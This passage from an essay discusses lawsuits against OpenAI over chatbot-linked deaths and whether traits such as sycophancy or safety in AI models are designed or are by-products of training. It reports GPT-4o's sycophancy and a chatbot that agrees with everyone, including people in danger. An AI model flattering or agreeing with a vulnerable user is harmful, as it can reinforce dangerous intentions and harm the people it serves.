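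OpenAI disputes the claims on other grounds. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. In its response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it.

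The company also blamed misuse. In its filing, it called the use unintended and unforeseeable, among other things, and cited terms that prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online services from many claims over content that others provide.

A court could accept some of these defences without deciding why GPT-4o was sycophantic. If ChatGPT did not cause a particular death, the reason for its personality is irrelevant to that claim. Foreseeability matters to both the legal and the philosophical questions, but whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically we describe it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued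 that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A company can be unable to predict one person's actions and still have good reason to expect that a chatbot which agrees with everyone will sometimes agree with someone in danger.

The litigation was still growing in late 2026. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg ruled that related cases in state court did not justify dismissing or pausing a federal wrongful death case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide the claims themselves, which include defective design and failure to warn. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told a judge in San Francisco that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's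 *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described families still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

### Welcome traits can be by-products too

Inferring a purpose from a welcome trait is hard for the same reasons as inferring one from an unwanted trait. Mosaics made the spandrels of St Mark's beautiful, but nobody built the arches to make space for mosaics. A model may be honest, polite or safe because its developer worked for that, or because a component chosen for another reason happened to make it so.

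The largest Tülu 3 model may be an example, because its safety score rose by about one point during reinforcement learning that did not reward safe behaviour. The improvement was welcome, but it looks like a by-product, or perhaps chance, since the change was small.

People tend to see harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. In an experiment that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003, participants read about a company chairman who starts a new programme to make money. He knows that it will also affect the environment and doesn't care. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said that he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same. Critics of an AI company may therefore be too quick to see intention in a harmful trait. The company, by contrast, is tempted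 to call harmful traits mistakes and to claim that it designed helpful ones that arose by chance.

The same evidence can test a developer's claim that it produced a good trait on purpose. A developer that aimed for low sycophancy should have measured it during development, and should be able to point to a version that it rejected for being too agreeable despite better scores elsewhere. Without such a record, the low rate may be real but depend on a component that the developer keeps only because it improves the model's mathematics. In that case, the developer could replace the component with a better one in the next recipe and lose the trait without anyone noticing.
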